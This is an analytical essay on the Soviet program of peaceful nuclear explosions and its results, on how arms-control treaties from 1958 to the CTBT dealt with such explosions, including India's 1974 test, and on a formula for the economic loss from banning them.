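Soviet engineers tried nuclear stimulation at seven oil and gas fields. They began in 1965 at a limestone oil field in the southern Urals whose output had fallen to about 100 tons a month. Three explosives of 2.3 to 7.6 kilotons raised production from some 20 nearby wells about 40 percent above earlier projections. Nordyke reports gains of 50 to 60 percent at a second oil field, code-named Grifon, and 60 to 80 percent at a third.

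The best gas result came from the Neva project in eastern Siberia, where a 15-kiloton explosion in 1976 broke up rock 1,522 meters down. An exploratory well 120 meters away had produced 3,000 to 5,000 cubic meters of gas a day, little enough to count as dry by Heiss's standard for American wells. In tests over the few months after the explosion, it produced more than 100,000 cubic meters a day (about 3.5 million cubic feet). However, short tests tend to overstate how much a well will produce over time. Flow from the explosion hole averaged over 100,000 cubic meters a day for three and a half months but had dropped to 50,000 by the end.

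The engineers fired five more stimulation shots at Neva, and the atomic energy ministry valued the whole effort at 100 million rubles in 1980 prices, or about 17 million per explosion. That figure is gross, and Nordyke gives no costs for explosives, drilling or safety to subtract from it.

Neva doesn't show that Gasbuggy would have paid off if the AEC had persisted. Neva's gas was in limestone and dolomite, while the American tests were in shale and sandstone. Nordyke suggests this is why Neva did two to three times better. Limestone is also the rock where gas companies could already use acid.

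Production figures exist for only four of the seven projects, and all four are favorable. The other three fields each got a single explosion and no follow-up. One was a gas field near Stavropol where the productive layer was only 5 to 13 meters thick, so most of the broken rock would have contained no gas. The average of the four published results is therefore almost certainly too high for the program as a whole.

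Radioactive contamination could cancel a published gain, as it did at Grifon. Operators there pumped water into the rock to push oil toward the wells. By 1978, according to Yanshin, radioactive cesium and strontium had appeared in wells near the two explosions, and over the next ten years the contamination spread to some 65 producing wells. The atomic energy ministry confirmed that refineries in the region refused the oil, so the reported gain of 50 to 60 percent can't count as a benefit for those years.

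### Runaway gas wells

The program's most impressive use of nuclear explosions was closing runaway wells. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a gas well at Urtabulak, in Uzbekistan. It caught fire and burned for almost three years, wasting more than 12 million cubic meters of gas a day. If the flow was steady, the total loss was about 12 billion cubic meters. The gas was poisonous, and attempts to cap the well only forced the gas into neighboring wells.

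In 1966 engineers drilled a slanting hole that passed roughly 35 meters from the well, about 1,500 meters down in a thick bed of clay. They set off a 30-kiloton explosive there, and the pressure squeezed the well shut. The flame went out 23 seconds later. In 1968 a 47-kiloton explosion closed another well nearby, although gas that had soaked into the rock above kept escaping for seven days.

By Nordyke's account, two more explosions sealed wells in Turkmenistan and Ukraine in 1972. The fifth and last attempt, a 37.6-kiloton explosion near the Arctic coast in 1981, did not stop a well losing 2.6 million cubic meters a day, perhaps because the engineers didn't know exactly where the well ran underground. The World Nuclear Association also reports one failure in five but describes the Ukrainian attempt as unsuccessful.

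The benefit at Urtabulak was large and quick, and required very few explosions. But runaway wells are rare emergencies, so closing them could never have supported an industry. Nordyke thinks methods available in the United States might have closed the same wells, in which case a country with those methods would have lost almost nothing by banning this technique.

### Ore, waste and coal

In 1972 engineers used a 2.1-kiloton explosive to break up phosphate ore in a mine on the Kola Peninsula, near Finland. They first cut a vertical slot about 50 meters from the explosive, on the far side of the ore. The shock wave reflected off the slot and shattered much more rock than it would have without the slot. A tunnel carried the radioactive debris away from the ore. A second test, in 1984, used two explosives of about 1.8 kilotons each.

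Together the tests broke more than 1.5 million tons of ore. Miners needed only 12 to 13 grams of chemical explosive per ton to break up the remaining large blocks, compared with the usual 80 to 100. They had removed 396,000 tons by 1990. Although the method had worked, it had produced no fertilizer by 1994, 22 years after the first explosion, because there was still no road for taking the ore to the refinery.

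Waste disposal worked better. In 1973 and 1974 engineers fired two 10-kiloton explosives about 2 kilometers down in dense rock near Sterlitamak, west of the southern Urals, to make room for liquid waste. Solids in the waste would have quickly clogged an ordinary disposal well. One site took more than 23 million cubic meters of waste from a soda factory between 1976 and 1993. The other took about 700,000 cubic meters of highly toxic refinery waste from 1983 to 1993. Monitoring wells detected no waste in the water-bearing layers above.

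The reported savings, in 1990 prices, were more than 70 million rubles at the first site and 100 to 200 million at the second, or about 3 rubles per cubic meter of factory waste and 140 to 290 per cubic meter of refinery waste. The refinery waste deserved a higher value because it was more dangerous and no other known method could dispose of it. But these savings are estimates of harm avoided, not money anyone paid or received, and the 50- to 90-fold gap per cubic meter shows how much they depend on the price assigned to pollution.

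In 1979 engineers set off a 0.3-kiloton nuclear explosive in the Yunkom coal mine in eastern Ukraine to relieve stresses that caused deadly bursts of rock and gas. According to the official account, the bursts became far fewer and weaker afterward and output rose, but the mine's director said there were essentially no positive results.

### Reservoirs and the Arctic canal

The program's first explosion, Chagan, was also its largest. In January 1965 engineers buried a 140-kiloton explosive 178 meters under a dry riverbed at the edge of the Semipalatinsk site. The crater was 408 meters wide and 100 meters deep, slightly larger than Sedan's. When the snow melted, the crater's raised rim dammed the river. One lake filled the crater and another formed behind the rim, and together they held about 16 million cubic meters of water. The minister in charge of the weapons program was reportedly the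 first person to swim there. Farmers still watered cattle there in the 1990s.

About 20 percent of Chagan's radioactive products escaped into the air, and some reached Japan, prompting the United States to complain of an apparent breach of the LTBT. Three decades later, radiation on the crater's rim was still more than 100 times the natural level, though it fell to normal within 150 meters. Soviet planners had seen a need for more than 50 such reservoirs in dry regions. They made one more crater in a streambed the same year as Chagan, and in 1969 and 1970 they tested whether deeper explosions could make the ground sink into usable basins, but no further reservoirs followed.

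The Soviet program's main excavation project was a canal to carry water south from the Pechora River, which flows to the Arctic, into the Kama and Volga and on to the shrinking Caspian Sea. Planners wanted to blast the central 65 of the canal's 112 kilometers with several hundred nuclear explosives, up to 20 at a time. They estimated that this would cut the canal's cost by half to two-thirds. The state planning agency approved the canal in 1969.

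A small row of explosions in hard rock gave good results, but the southern 35 kilometers of the nuclear section ran mostly through wet, loose sediment. In March 1971 engineers tested that ground with Taiga, a row of three 15-kiloton explosives buried about 127 meters deep. The trench was 700 meters long and 340 meters wide, almost 50 percent larger than expected, but its sides slumped and left it only 10 to 15 meters deep. Sweden and the United States detected the fallout and protested, even though the explosives produced much less fission debris than Chagan's.

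The Taiga test provides some evidence of how a nuclear trench behaves in wet ground, a question Plowshare left open. It suggests that the American planners' cost estimates, which relied on craters in dry Nevada soil and rock, were too low for at least some terrain. Panama's rock differed from Russian river sediment, so the test doesn't settle what would have happened in Panama.

Soviet officials kept the canal in their plans for years after Taiga and tried to find a reading of the LTBT that would permit it. The treaty hindered the project but did not end it. Scientists and officials came to fear what moving so much Arctic water would do to the environment and the climate, and by the mid-1980s the government had largely abandoned its big river diversions, including this one. Those objections would have applied equally to a canal dug without nuclear explosives.

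### Radioactive releases

Engineers designed 112 of the 122 explosions to stay underground. Nordyke counted five that released radioactivity soon after firing. Gas escaped at 26 sites in all, mostly later, when workers drilled back into the cavities or started using them.

The worst accident was Kraton-3, a 22-kiloton seismic shot in Siberia in August 1978. Drilling or filling the hole had thawed the permafrost around it, and the plug failed when the explosive went off. Steam and radioactive gas burst out and drifted 150 kilometers over uninhabited forest and tundra. A survey in 1990 found radiation close to 100 times the natural level beside the hole and more than 10 times the natural level in places 5 kilometers away. Workers later cleaned up part of the area and left an exclusion zone with a 2-kilometer radius.

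The 1974 Crystal explosion was meant to create a dam for a diamond mine in the same region. The 1.7-kiloton blast pushed up a low mound, and radioactive gas escaped through the cracks. Some reports call the dam a failure. Nordyke names Crystal and Kraton-3 as the two exceptions to the site cleanup, but also cites a measurement showing normal radiation at Crystal after workers covered the mound with 6 meters of rock. These findings can both be true because the rock blocks radiation without removing its source.

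These readings end in the mid-1990s, only a few years after the Astrakhan cavities began to fail. The flooded cavities could go on leaking for much longer, so the program's final cost was still unknown when Nordyke wrote. More than 100 sites with buried radioactive material will need permanent restrictions and monitoring, and none of the ruble estimates includes that cost.

### How far the results can be trusted

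The Soviet record is good evidence of what nuclear explosions could physically do. The explosions closed wells, made caverns that held fuel for years and increased the flow of oil and gas from some limestone fields. Plowshare's engineers had expected much of this, and the Soviet tests confirmed it.

The evidence is much weaker on whether any of it was worth the money. El Paso and the oil companies withdrew when their own money was at stake. Soviet ministries spent state money at officially set prices, so their willingness to sponsor an explosion is weaker evidence of its value. Nordyke judges the oil and gas results favorable relative to their cost, and the program's data quite favorable overall, but doesn't list the costs alongside the gains.

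Secrecy distorts the comparison in another way. Soviet officials seldom told people living near the sites what they were doing, and residents around the Yunkom mine learned of the explosion only years later. Coloradans, by contrast, could sue, complain and vote. The lack of early protest in the Soviet Union is therefore no evidence that people there would have accepted the risk or agreed to burn slightly radioactive gas at home.

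The atomic energy ministry also decided which results to publish, and it had every reason to show the program in a good light. Its reports of failures, such as flooded salt cavities and refineries turning away Grifon's oil, are therefore more credible than its reports of success. The 100 million rubles at Neva may be the most favorable figure it could find. The ministry never reported a purpose for seven explosions at Azgir that Nordyke includes among his 13 heavy-element explosions, and he suggests that some of the seven may have been weapons tests.

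### Why the successes were not repeated

If the successful applications worked as well as reported, their sponsors should have wanted more of them. They were free to fire contained explosions from 1965 to 1988, apart from an 18-month pause in 1985 and 1986, but only seismic sounding and storage in salt deposits saw wide use, accounting for 64 of the 122 explosions. In 1977 the Soviet government was also willing to give up all peaceful explosions as part of a proposed test ban, so its leaders can't have thought them indispensable.

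Several of the uses had practical limits. Oil stimulation would have required a very large number of explosions to make a difference nationally, and any of them could have gone wrong as Grifon did. For the phosphate mine, a road would have been more useful than another explosion. Engineers made no more storage cavities after 1984, and once the Astrakhan cavities started to shrink, they had a strong reason not to.

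Nordyke found the results of waste disposal highly successful and could not explain why nobody built a third site. Chemical producers showed no interest, even when they could have had one. One possible reason is that Soviet factories commonly dumped their waste into rivers and lakes for free, so safe disposal would have saved them nothing, however much it benefited people downstream. If so, the lack of a third site reflects bad incentives and does not show that the method was worthless.

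Arms control did not stop any of these uses while its sponsors were trying to expand it. The clearest case of a restriction blocking a proposal came after the program ended. In 1991 Chetek, a private Russian company with close ties to the weapons laboratories, offered to destroy chemical weapons by packing them around nuclear explosives in Arctic tunnels. It argued that one or two 150-kiloton blasts could eliminate Russia's stockpile of about 50,000 tons, but a misfire could have released huge amounts of poison. Chetek asked to start with a demonstration on 20 tons in 1992, but the Russian government would not suspend its testing moratorium. By the end of 1993 the company seemed to have disappeared.

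## Why peaceful explosions could not be separated from weapons

Weapons laboratories designed the peaceful explosives in both the United States and the Soviet Union, and what the designers learned from working on peaceful devices helped them with weapons, and vice versa. A device for digging a canal can be heavier and bulkier than a warhead, and its makers care more about limiting the radioactivity it leaves behind. But designing either one depends on predicting how a nuclear explosive will behave, and the surest way to check a prediction is to fire the device. *PNE Treaty*, the U.S. Department of State's commentary on a 1976 agreement with the Soviet Union, states that there was "no essential distinction" between the two technologies.

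An outside observer cannot tell how much the designers have learned from a peaceful explosion. Nordyke points out that a team could try a new idea in a peaceful device and learn whether it worked from the size of the explosion or from microscopic debris. The team would not need instruments that a visitor might notice, and a visitor who did not already know the design could prove little from the debris.

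Even the size of an explosion was hard to judge from abroad. For years, analysts used a standard equation to estimate Soviet yields from seismic waves. Its estimates were much too high for nearly all of the 102 contained peaceful explosions that Nordyke checked, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

Using nuclear explosions to hollow out salt for fuel storage would also have created cavities in which a country could hide weapons tests. In 1958 American negotiators argued that a test inside a large cavity would produce a seismic signal 100 to 300 times weaker than usual. Soviet negotiators rejected the idea, but in 1966 American researchers fired a small nuclear device in a salt cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion and recorded a signal about 72 times weaker.

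Countries that already have nuclear weapons might use peaceful explosions to improve them. A country without nuclear weapons proves that it can build a working bomb when it carries out its first peaceful explosion.

### Four safeguards from 1958

In the fall of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on ending weapons tests. The Americans wanted to keep Plowshare going under a ban, and staff at the weapons laboratories came up with four ways to stop peaceful explosions from helping weapons designers.

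| Safeguard | What it protected | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign observers watch, and nobody measures how the device performs | The owner's secrets and its freedom to use its newest devices | Confidence that the owner had learned nothing |
| Each country puts devices into a guarded international stockpile before the ban begins | The ban on new designs, and the owner's secrets | Cleaner explosives that nobody had developed yet |
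| Each side fires only devices supplied by its rival | The ban on testing one's own designs | Independence from the rival, and probably all but its oldest models |
| All the nuclear powers inspect the inside of each device | Equal knowledge, so that no side could gain in secret | The secrecy of the design |

The safeguard that suited Plowshare best, observation without measurement, was also the least reassuring to the other side. The three stricter safeguards would probably have left engineers with obsolete devices, a serious drawback for excavation. American laboratories later needed nine tests between 1963 and 1970 to develop an explosive clean enough for digging. A safeguard strict enough to satisfy Moscow would have ruled out those tests, and without them, digging a canal would have spread far more radioactivity over people living nearby.

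The AEC recommended the stockpile, but a country could deposit a design it had never fired and test it years later by using it to dig a canal. In January 1959 the American ambassador, James Wadsworth, offered the Soviet delegation a combination of safeguards. A country would announce each explosion four months ahead. It would either take the device from the stockpile or use a new one after showing the other parties its interior and detailed drawings.

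In December 1958 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, rejected nuclear explosions "for any purpose whatsoever." Ten days later his foreign minister said they might be acceptable if East and West fired equal numbers and opened every device to inspection. In February Tsarapkin also asked for blueprints in advance. The requirement for equal numbers would have given Moscow a veto, since it could have blocked American projects by having none of its own.

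Opening the devices to inspection was a major concession for the United States. Edward Teller had told Congress in March 1958 that such inspections were one of many reasons to oppose a test ban, because they would reveal closely guarded information. The United States still accepted full disclosure and inspection in March 1961. The three governments never put the arrangement into practice, because the Soviet Union resumed weapons testing later that year and the conference ended in January 1962.

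The nuclear powers could, in principle, have made peaceful explosions safe for one another by giving up secrecy. This would not have worked with countries that had no nuclear weapons, because their inspectors would have learned how to build them.

### The rule against debris across borders

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) addressed fallout but not what countries could learn about weapons from peaceful explosions. It banned any underground explosion that "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country that conducted it. The first American draft would have allowed peaceful explosions even in the atmosphere if all the parties agreed, but the Soviets objected and the Americans dropped the provision.

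The treaty set no threshold for how much radioactive debris could cross a border. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the AEC, told senators that an explosion would break the treaty if enough debris reached another country for that country to establish that a recent test had caused it, so even a harmless trace could be a violation. The Russian text, which has equal legal force, is looser and refers to radioactive material falling outside the country that set off the explosion.

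Starting in 1969, Soviet officials asked the United States to replace the detection standard with a health-based limit. In September 1974 President Gerald Ford asked for advice, and officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the AEC and other agencies replied with the National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee's *Report Prepared by an Interagency Study Group of the National Security Council*. They concluded that large excavations would violate the treaty's text in either language.

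The planned Pechora-Kama canal was expected to take about 250 explosions of 40 to 600 kilotons. Japan and China would have easily detected the fallout, and the United States would have detected less of it, but the added radiation would have been a small fraction of what people receive from natural sources. The rule against debris reaching other countries was therefore much stricter than public health required, and this extra strictness caused some of the loss in excavation. But a rule based on health would have been harder to enforce, because governments would have had to argue about doses instead of checking whether debris had arrived.

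The officials considered several ways to change the treaty:

- A formal amendment needed the approval of a majority of the 104 parties, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Other countries could ask for something in return, such as a promise to end all testing.
- The main parties could reinterpret the treaty to allow "reasonable" amounts of debris. That would contradict its wording, and it would give no basis for treating canals differently from weapons tests.
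- They could agree not to protest against particular projects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called this illegal and not worth serious consideration.

President Ford received three options without a recommendation. The United States could agree to consider amending the treaty, which would improve its chances of getting inspectors onto Soviet sites and allow it to dig canals for other countries. But the Soviet Union would get most of the benefit, because the United States had no excavation plans and expected environmental objections to block any at home. Refusing would protect the treaty but might prevent a new agreement limiting the size of weapons tests. The United States could also stay neutral and leave the Soviet Union to seek an amendment alone, but if a majority then supported the amendment, an American veto would look like bad faith.

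The officials also worried that if the superpowers allowed themselves canal explosions, a country that had joined the LTBT but not the NPT might test a weapon and call it excavation research. These countries included Israel, Egypt, Brazil, Spain, South Africa and India, which had recently given the officials reason for concern.

### India's explosion of May 1974

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device in a shaft 330 feet deep at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The Nuclear Museum puts its force at 8 kilotons, while news reports at the time put it at 10 to 15. All India Radio announced an explosion "for peaceful purposes." According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), the test surprised the US government partly because American intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of one.

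In November 1964, weeks after China's first nuclear test, Indian Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri spoke in parliament of nuclear devices that could make big tunnels and clear away mountains. Abraham and Ramana, two scholars of India's nuclear program, consider this the point when he in effect approved work on a peaceful explosive. According to an account in The Wire, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi gave the final order in early 1974 over the objections of close advisers. The account draws on the autobiography of Raja Ramanna, the scientist chiefly responsible for the design.

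India had a legal reason to call the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the condition that India use it and its products only for peaceful purposes. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor on similar terms. By calling the explosion peaceful, India could say it had kept both promises, but American diplomats had already told the Indian government in 1970 that using the plutonium in any nuclear explosive would break its guarantee.

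India argued in a booklet, *India's War on Want* (a copy is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library), that the explosion had complied with the LTBT because it was underground and released no fallout. India had never signed the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. The NPT let the nuclear powers go on testing weapons but barred all its other members from setting off even peaceful explosions of their own. Article V offered those members only explosions that the nuclear powers would carry out for them.

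They also defended the program as economic policy. Engineers might use nuclear explosives to open mines, dig tunnels, divert rivers, build dams or break up deep beds of lignite, a soft coal that could then burn underground to make gas. The test had cost less than half a million dollars, and atomic research took about a third of one percent of planned public spending. They complained of a double standard, since foreign governments had largely stopped objecting to China's open-air weapons tests. They proposed a ban on all weapons tests that would permit peaceful explosions under the same international rules for every country.

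The legal argument about the LTBT was sound, and the complaint about unequal treatment had some force. In the summer of 1974 the superpowers were preparing to negotiate rules for peaceful explosions, which India cited in support of its position. But even under equal rules, every country that fired a device would have learned how to make a bomb. Other parts of the case were weaker. The writers said India had used entirely Indian technology and materials, although the plutonium came from a Canadian reactor. They also said the military had no role in atomic research, but the army had dug the shaft.

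Ramanna later said that "the Pokhran test was a bomb" and "not all that peaceful." India's next nuclear explosions, in 1998, were openly part of a weapons program. The officials of 1974 may still have been sincere in calling the test peaceful. The defense minister, Jagjivan Ram, said at the time that the armed forces knew the device was not for them. But India kept the knowledge after those officials had left, and no inspection in 1974 could have ruled out a later government using it for weapons.

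Most of the neighbors quoted in the booklet accepted India's assurances, but Pakistan called the test "nuclear blackmail" and canceled a meeting of foreign ministers. Pakistan had already started its own weapons effort after losing a war to India in 1971, and the test probably strengthened that effort. A National Security Archive collection shows that by 1983 the US State Department had "unambiguous evidence" of a Pakistani weapons program.

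### Tighter controls on nuclear exports

Canada ended its support for India's nuclear program, and India lost much of the foreign help that its civilian reactors had depended on. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). In August 1974, Kissinger decided to bring together the main countries that exported nuclear technology. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

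By late 1975 the suppliers had agreed on a list of nuclear equipment and materials and on conditions for selling them. They published both in 1978. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) describes the terms. A buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosions, so it could not repeat India's argument about peaceful ones. It also had to physically protect the materials, accept international inspection, and get the supplier's permission before enriching uranium above 20 percent in an imported plant. Suppliers agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

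The controls had large gaps. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, including those they had built themselves. France refused, partly because it feared looking like a member of a "cartel" of nuclear haves. The group stopped meeting in 1978. By then Britain had known for about two years that Pakistan was buying useful equipment that was not on the list. But the suppliers had no forum for discussing it, and Stewart found that they took several years to agree on controls for particular items.

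The Nuclear Suppliers Group met again in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, and agreed to require full inspections and to control dual-use equipment. It later exempted India. An American official who had helped found the group wrote that the 1975 rules closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from building a bomb with its own technology.

These controls applied to ordinary reactors and fuel, which are far more useful than nuclear excavation. By describing a bomb test as peaceful, India made it harder for other countries to buy nuclear power equipment.

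### A limit on size in 1976

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Either country could have evaded the limit by firing a larger device elsewhere and describing it as a canal project, so they also began negotiating a treaty on peaceful explosions. That November, the U.S. Embassy reported in *Telegram 16952 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that the chief Soviet negotiator, Igor Morokhov, wanted no limits on the number or size of these explosions.

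The two governments signed the treaty in May 1976. It limited a single peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons and a group fired together to 1,500. A group could exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other country could measure each explosion, which its observers could do by placing sensors in holes near the explosives. Nordyke notes that no earlier American arms control agreement had included on-site observation. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the two countries also reaffirmed the LTBT, so the debris rule did not change. The 150-kiloton limit also ruled out the largest explosives in the Pechora-Kama plan.

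The treaty limited the size of an explosion, which outsiders could measure on site, but not what designers learned from it. They could still test a new idea in a peaceful device of less than 150 kilotons. That hardly mattered in 1976, because they could do so legally at a weapons test site. Under a ban on all weapons tests, peaceful explosions would have been the only legal ones, and the loophole would have been much more valuable.

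Neither country ever set off a group of explosions large enough to require observers. In the late 1980s negotiators lowered the thresholds to 35 kilotons for on-site inspection and 50 kilotons for direct measurement. The treaty took effect in 1990, two years after the last peaceful explosion.

### The Soviet offers of 1977

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union resumed talks on a complete test ban, peaceful explosions became one of the main obstacles. By then the American and Soviet positions had reversed. The United States had ended Plowshare and refused to allow any exception for peaceful explosions, while Morokhov, on the Soviet side, pressed for one.

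One night in the fall of 1977, Morokhov and his deputy made three informal suggestions to members of the American delegation. The two countries could use each other's devices, give each other complete access to their designs, or develop and build peaceful explosives together. Only the last idea was new, and it would have been unthinkable in 1958. Joint development would have kept either side from gaining an advantage in secret, but scientists in both countries would have gone on designing nuclear explosives. Other governments would also have had reason to ask why they could not do the same.

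The Americans paid little attention. On November 2 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced that his country would accept a moratorium on peaceful explosions for as long as the test ban lasted. Warnke told President Carter in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the Soviet delegation had offered that morning to attach the moratorium to the treaty as a protocol. Other disputes then stalled the talks, and the Reagan administration abandoned them. The moratorium depended on the treaty, which was never concluded, so Soviet engineers continued peaceful explosions until 1988.

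### China's exception and the review clause

Negotiations on the CTBT began in Geneva in January 1994. The United States and Britain wanted to ban every nuclear explosion, France supported them, and Russia accepted this. China demanded an exception for peaceful explosions, although it had never shown interest in them. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a technology that might prove useful.

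*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes how the exception for peaceful explosions failed. Johnson, who had campaigned for a test ban and reported on the talks, opposed the exception. China wanted to limit peaceful explosions to the five recognized nuclear powers, under strict monitoring. India proposed adding any country that had already carried out a peaceful explosion, which would have included India. Pakistan opposed any exception.

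In February 1996 Iran suggested allowing a peaceful explosion in exceptional circumstances if four-fifths of the treaty's members agreed. Russia circulated the idea of a moratorium that would last until someone could carry out such explosions without any military benefit. Several governments liked these compromises because they thought nobody would ever meet the conditions. But opponents pointed out that even an unused exception could do harm, because laboratories could hire nuclear weapons designers to look for ways of meeting the conditions. Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico led the opposition, and support for the compromises collapsed.

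On June 6, 1996, China said it would accept a temporary ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. It still wanted every review conference to consider lifting the ban, and Canada helped it draft a weaker provision that became part of Article VIII. Under the final text, any member may ask a review conference to consider allowing underground peaceful explosions. If every member at the conference agrees, the conference must start work on an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits." Members would then have to adopt the amendment by consensus at a separate conference.

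A single country can therefore stop the process at either stage. The condition about military benefits is at least as hard to meet, because it requires solving the problem that the three powers faced in 1958. Nobody can make a request yet, because the first review conference is not due until ten years after the treaty enters into force.

### The treaty in 2026

The CTBT cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and as of April 2026 nine had not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed but had no ratification in effect, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, report that support has weakened. Russia withdrew its ratification in October 2023. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Defense Department to resume nuclear weapons testing on an "equal basis" with other countries,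 though it was unclear at first whether he meant explosions or missile tests. Later that year the United States was the only country to vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of hiding a nuclear test in an underground chamber in June 2020. China denied it. The treaty's monitoring network had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but they were too small to reveal their cause. Inspectors could visit the site only if the treaty were in force. For now, the recognized nuclear powers observe voluntary moratoria on testing, and the older treaties still apply to their members.

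### How much security the ban bought

The main advantage of banning peaceful explosions is that it makes a test ban simple to apply. Once someone has shown that a nuclear explosion took place, nobody has to judge its purpose or what its designers learned. If the treaty had exempted peaceful explosions, governments could have spent years arguing over each case, as they did over India's explosion. The ban also gives weapons laboratories one less reason to keep design teams at work, and a member government can no longer test its first bomb and call it a peaceful explosion.

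It is much harder to show that the ban stopped any particular country from getting the bomb. The nuclear powers tested weapons legally for most of this period and had little need for a peaceful pretext. Israel had built a bomb by 1967 without announcing any test. Pakistan tested its weapons openly in 1998, and North Korea began doing so in 2006. The CTBT came 22 years after India's explosion and has never entered into force, so it cannot explain why so few countries followed India in the 1970s and 1980s.

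In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and after India's test the CIA listed ten more that might build them. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, writing in Asterisk, attributes this limited spread to American and Soviet protection for allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a growing belief that respectable countries do not have nuclear weapons. These causes reinforced one another, and nobody can reliably measure how much the refusal to accept peaceful explosions contributed.

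The countries most likely to copy India were Argentina and Brazil. Both had weapons programs, and both had been reluctant to join the NPT, which offered access to peaceful explosions partly to win them over. Neither ever exploded a nuclear device. The hostile reaction to India's test may have helped discourage them, but they had other reasons to hold back, so their restraint is only weak evidence that the ban had an effect.

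## How large the loss was once substitutes are counted

A short formula separates the factors that determine the forgone benefit of banning peaceful explosions. It is an accounting aid, not a result from the literature on Plowshare:

L = q[p × a × (V − S) − H]

- L is the loss from the restriction, per well or per year.
- q is the chance that the use would have gone ahead without the restriction.
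- p is the chance that it would have worked.
- a is the share of the market that would have accepted the product.
- V is the value of the use, after ordinary costs such as drilling.
- S is the value of the best substitute, after its own costs.
- H is the expected harm from the use, such as leaks and cleanup, beyond any harm the substitute does.

H leaves out the harm from proliferation because preventing that harm is the benefit of the restriction, and subtracting it here would count it twice. If S is larger than V, the loss is zero. If H makes the bracket negative, but operators would have gone ahead because the harm would have fallen on their neighbors, the restriction produced a gain.

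### The $82 million and the cost of a routine well

The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that gas sales would have left $49.2 million to $69.7 million of the gas program's $82 million cost unrecovered. Whether that shortfall belongs in the formula depends on the date of the decision. A ban in 1957 would have saved the whole $82 million, so an analyst judging a 1957 ban should subtract the shortfall. By 1974 the government had already spent the money, so only the costs and earnings of future wells mattered.

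Nordyke writes that nuclear gas stimulation needed hundreds of wells over several decades to be viable. Spread over 300 wells, the $82 million comes to about $273,000 per well. Only the one profitable well that Morgenstern and Heiss modeled could have covered that amount.

Nobody ever drilled a routine nuclear-stimulated gas well, so its cost can only be guessed, but it would have had to be far lower than the cost of the tests to be profitable. The Rulison test had a budget of $6.5 million, and Pell reports that it cost Austral Oil, its industrial sponsor, nearly double the original estimate. The well produced almost 6 million cubic meters of gas in one month, worth about $32,000 at the 1960s price of 15 cents per thousand cubic feet. Even if the flow had never declined, gas sales would have taken 17 years to repay the original budget.

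Gas later became much more expensive, reaching about $2.60 per thousand cubic feet at the wellhead in 1983. That might seem to rescue the nuclear method, but a higher price makes the substitute more valuable too. If P is the price, Q the amount of gas each method recovers and C its cost, then

V − S = P(Q_nuclear − Q_substitute) − (C_nuclear − C_substitute)

When nuclear explosions and the substitute method recover about the same amount of gas, the loss from giving up explosions depends only on the difference in cost between the two, not on the price of gas. High gas prices therefore strengthen the case for explosions only where explosions would have reached gas that no other method could.

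### Who would have bought the gas

In practice the market share, a, was zero for all three tests. Pell reports that the AEC would not let Austral sell Rulison's gas. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, refused to allow sales from Rio Blanco because technicians had found the dangerous fission product strontium-90 the year before.

Tritium was becoming less of a problem. For Rio Blanco, the weapons laboratory built an explosive less than 8 inches wide that produced under 0.2 grams of tritium. Nordyke reports that the initial concentration in the gas fell from 0.7 microcuries per liter at Gasbuggy to 0.175 at Rulison and 0.028 at Rio Blanco, a 25-fold drop in less than six years. He also cites an estimate that cooking in an unvented kitchen with gas at 0.01 microcuries per liter would give a person 1.3 millirem a year, less than 1 percent of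 the natural dose. Scaled to the initial concentrations, the annual dose from undiluted gas would be about 91 millirem for Gasbuggy and under 4 for Rio Blanco.

Customers might still have refused gas that carried such a small radiation dose. An economist would normally count their refusal as lowering the gas's value, because a product is worth what people will pay for it, even when they overestimate the danger. But attitudes can change, so the share of customers who would have accepted the gas in 1974 is a poor guide to the share in 2000.

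The government also made companies less likely to go ahead, for reasons that had nothing to do with preventing proliferation. In 1967, after Gasbuggy, it raised industry's share of an experiment's field costs from half to 90 percent, which Nordyke says discouraged companies considerably.

An example shows how these factors combine. Suppose a successful well would have been worth $1 million, which is within the range for the best hypothetical well. The other inputs are invented: an even chance that a well works (p = 0.5), a quarter of the market willing to buy (a = 0.25), expected harm of $50,000 and an even chance that companies would have gone ahead (q = 0.5). With no substitute, the loss is

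0.5 × [0.5 × 0.25 × $1,000,000 − $50,000] = $37,500 per well

or about $11 million for 300 wells. If another method would have earned $600,000 from the same gas, the bracket falls to zero and so does the loss. The substitute doesn't have to be as good as the nuclear method to remove the loss, because the nuclear method also carries the risks of failure, refusal and contamination.

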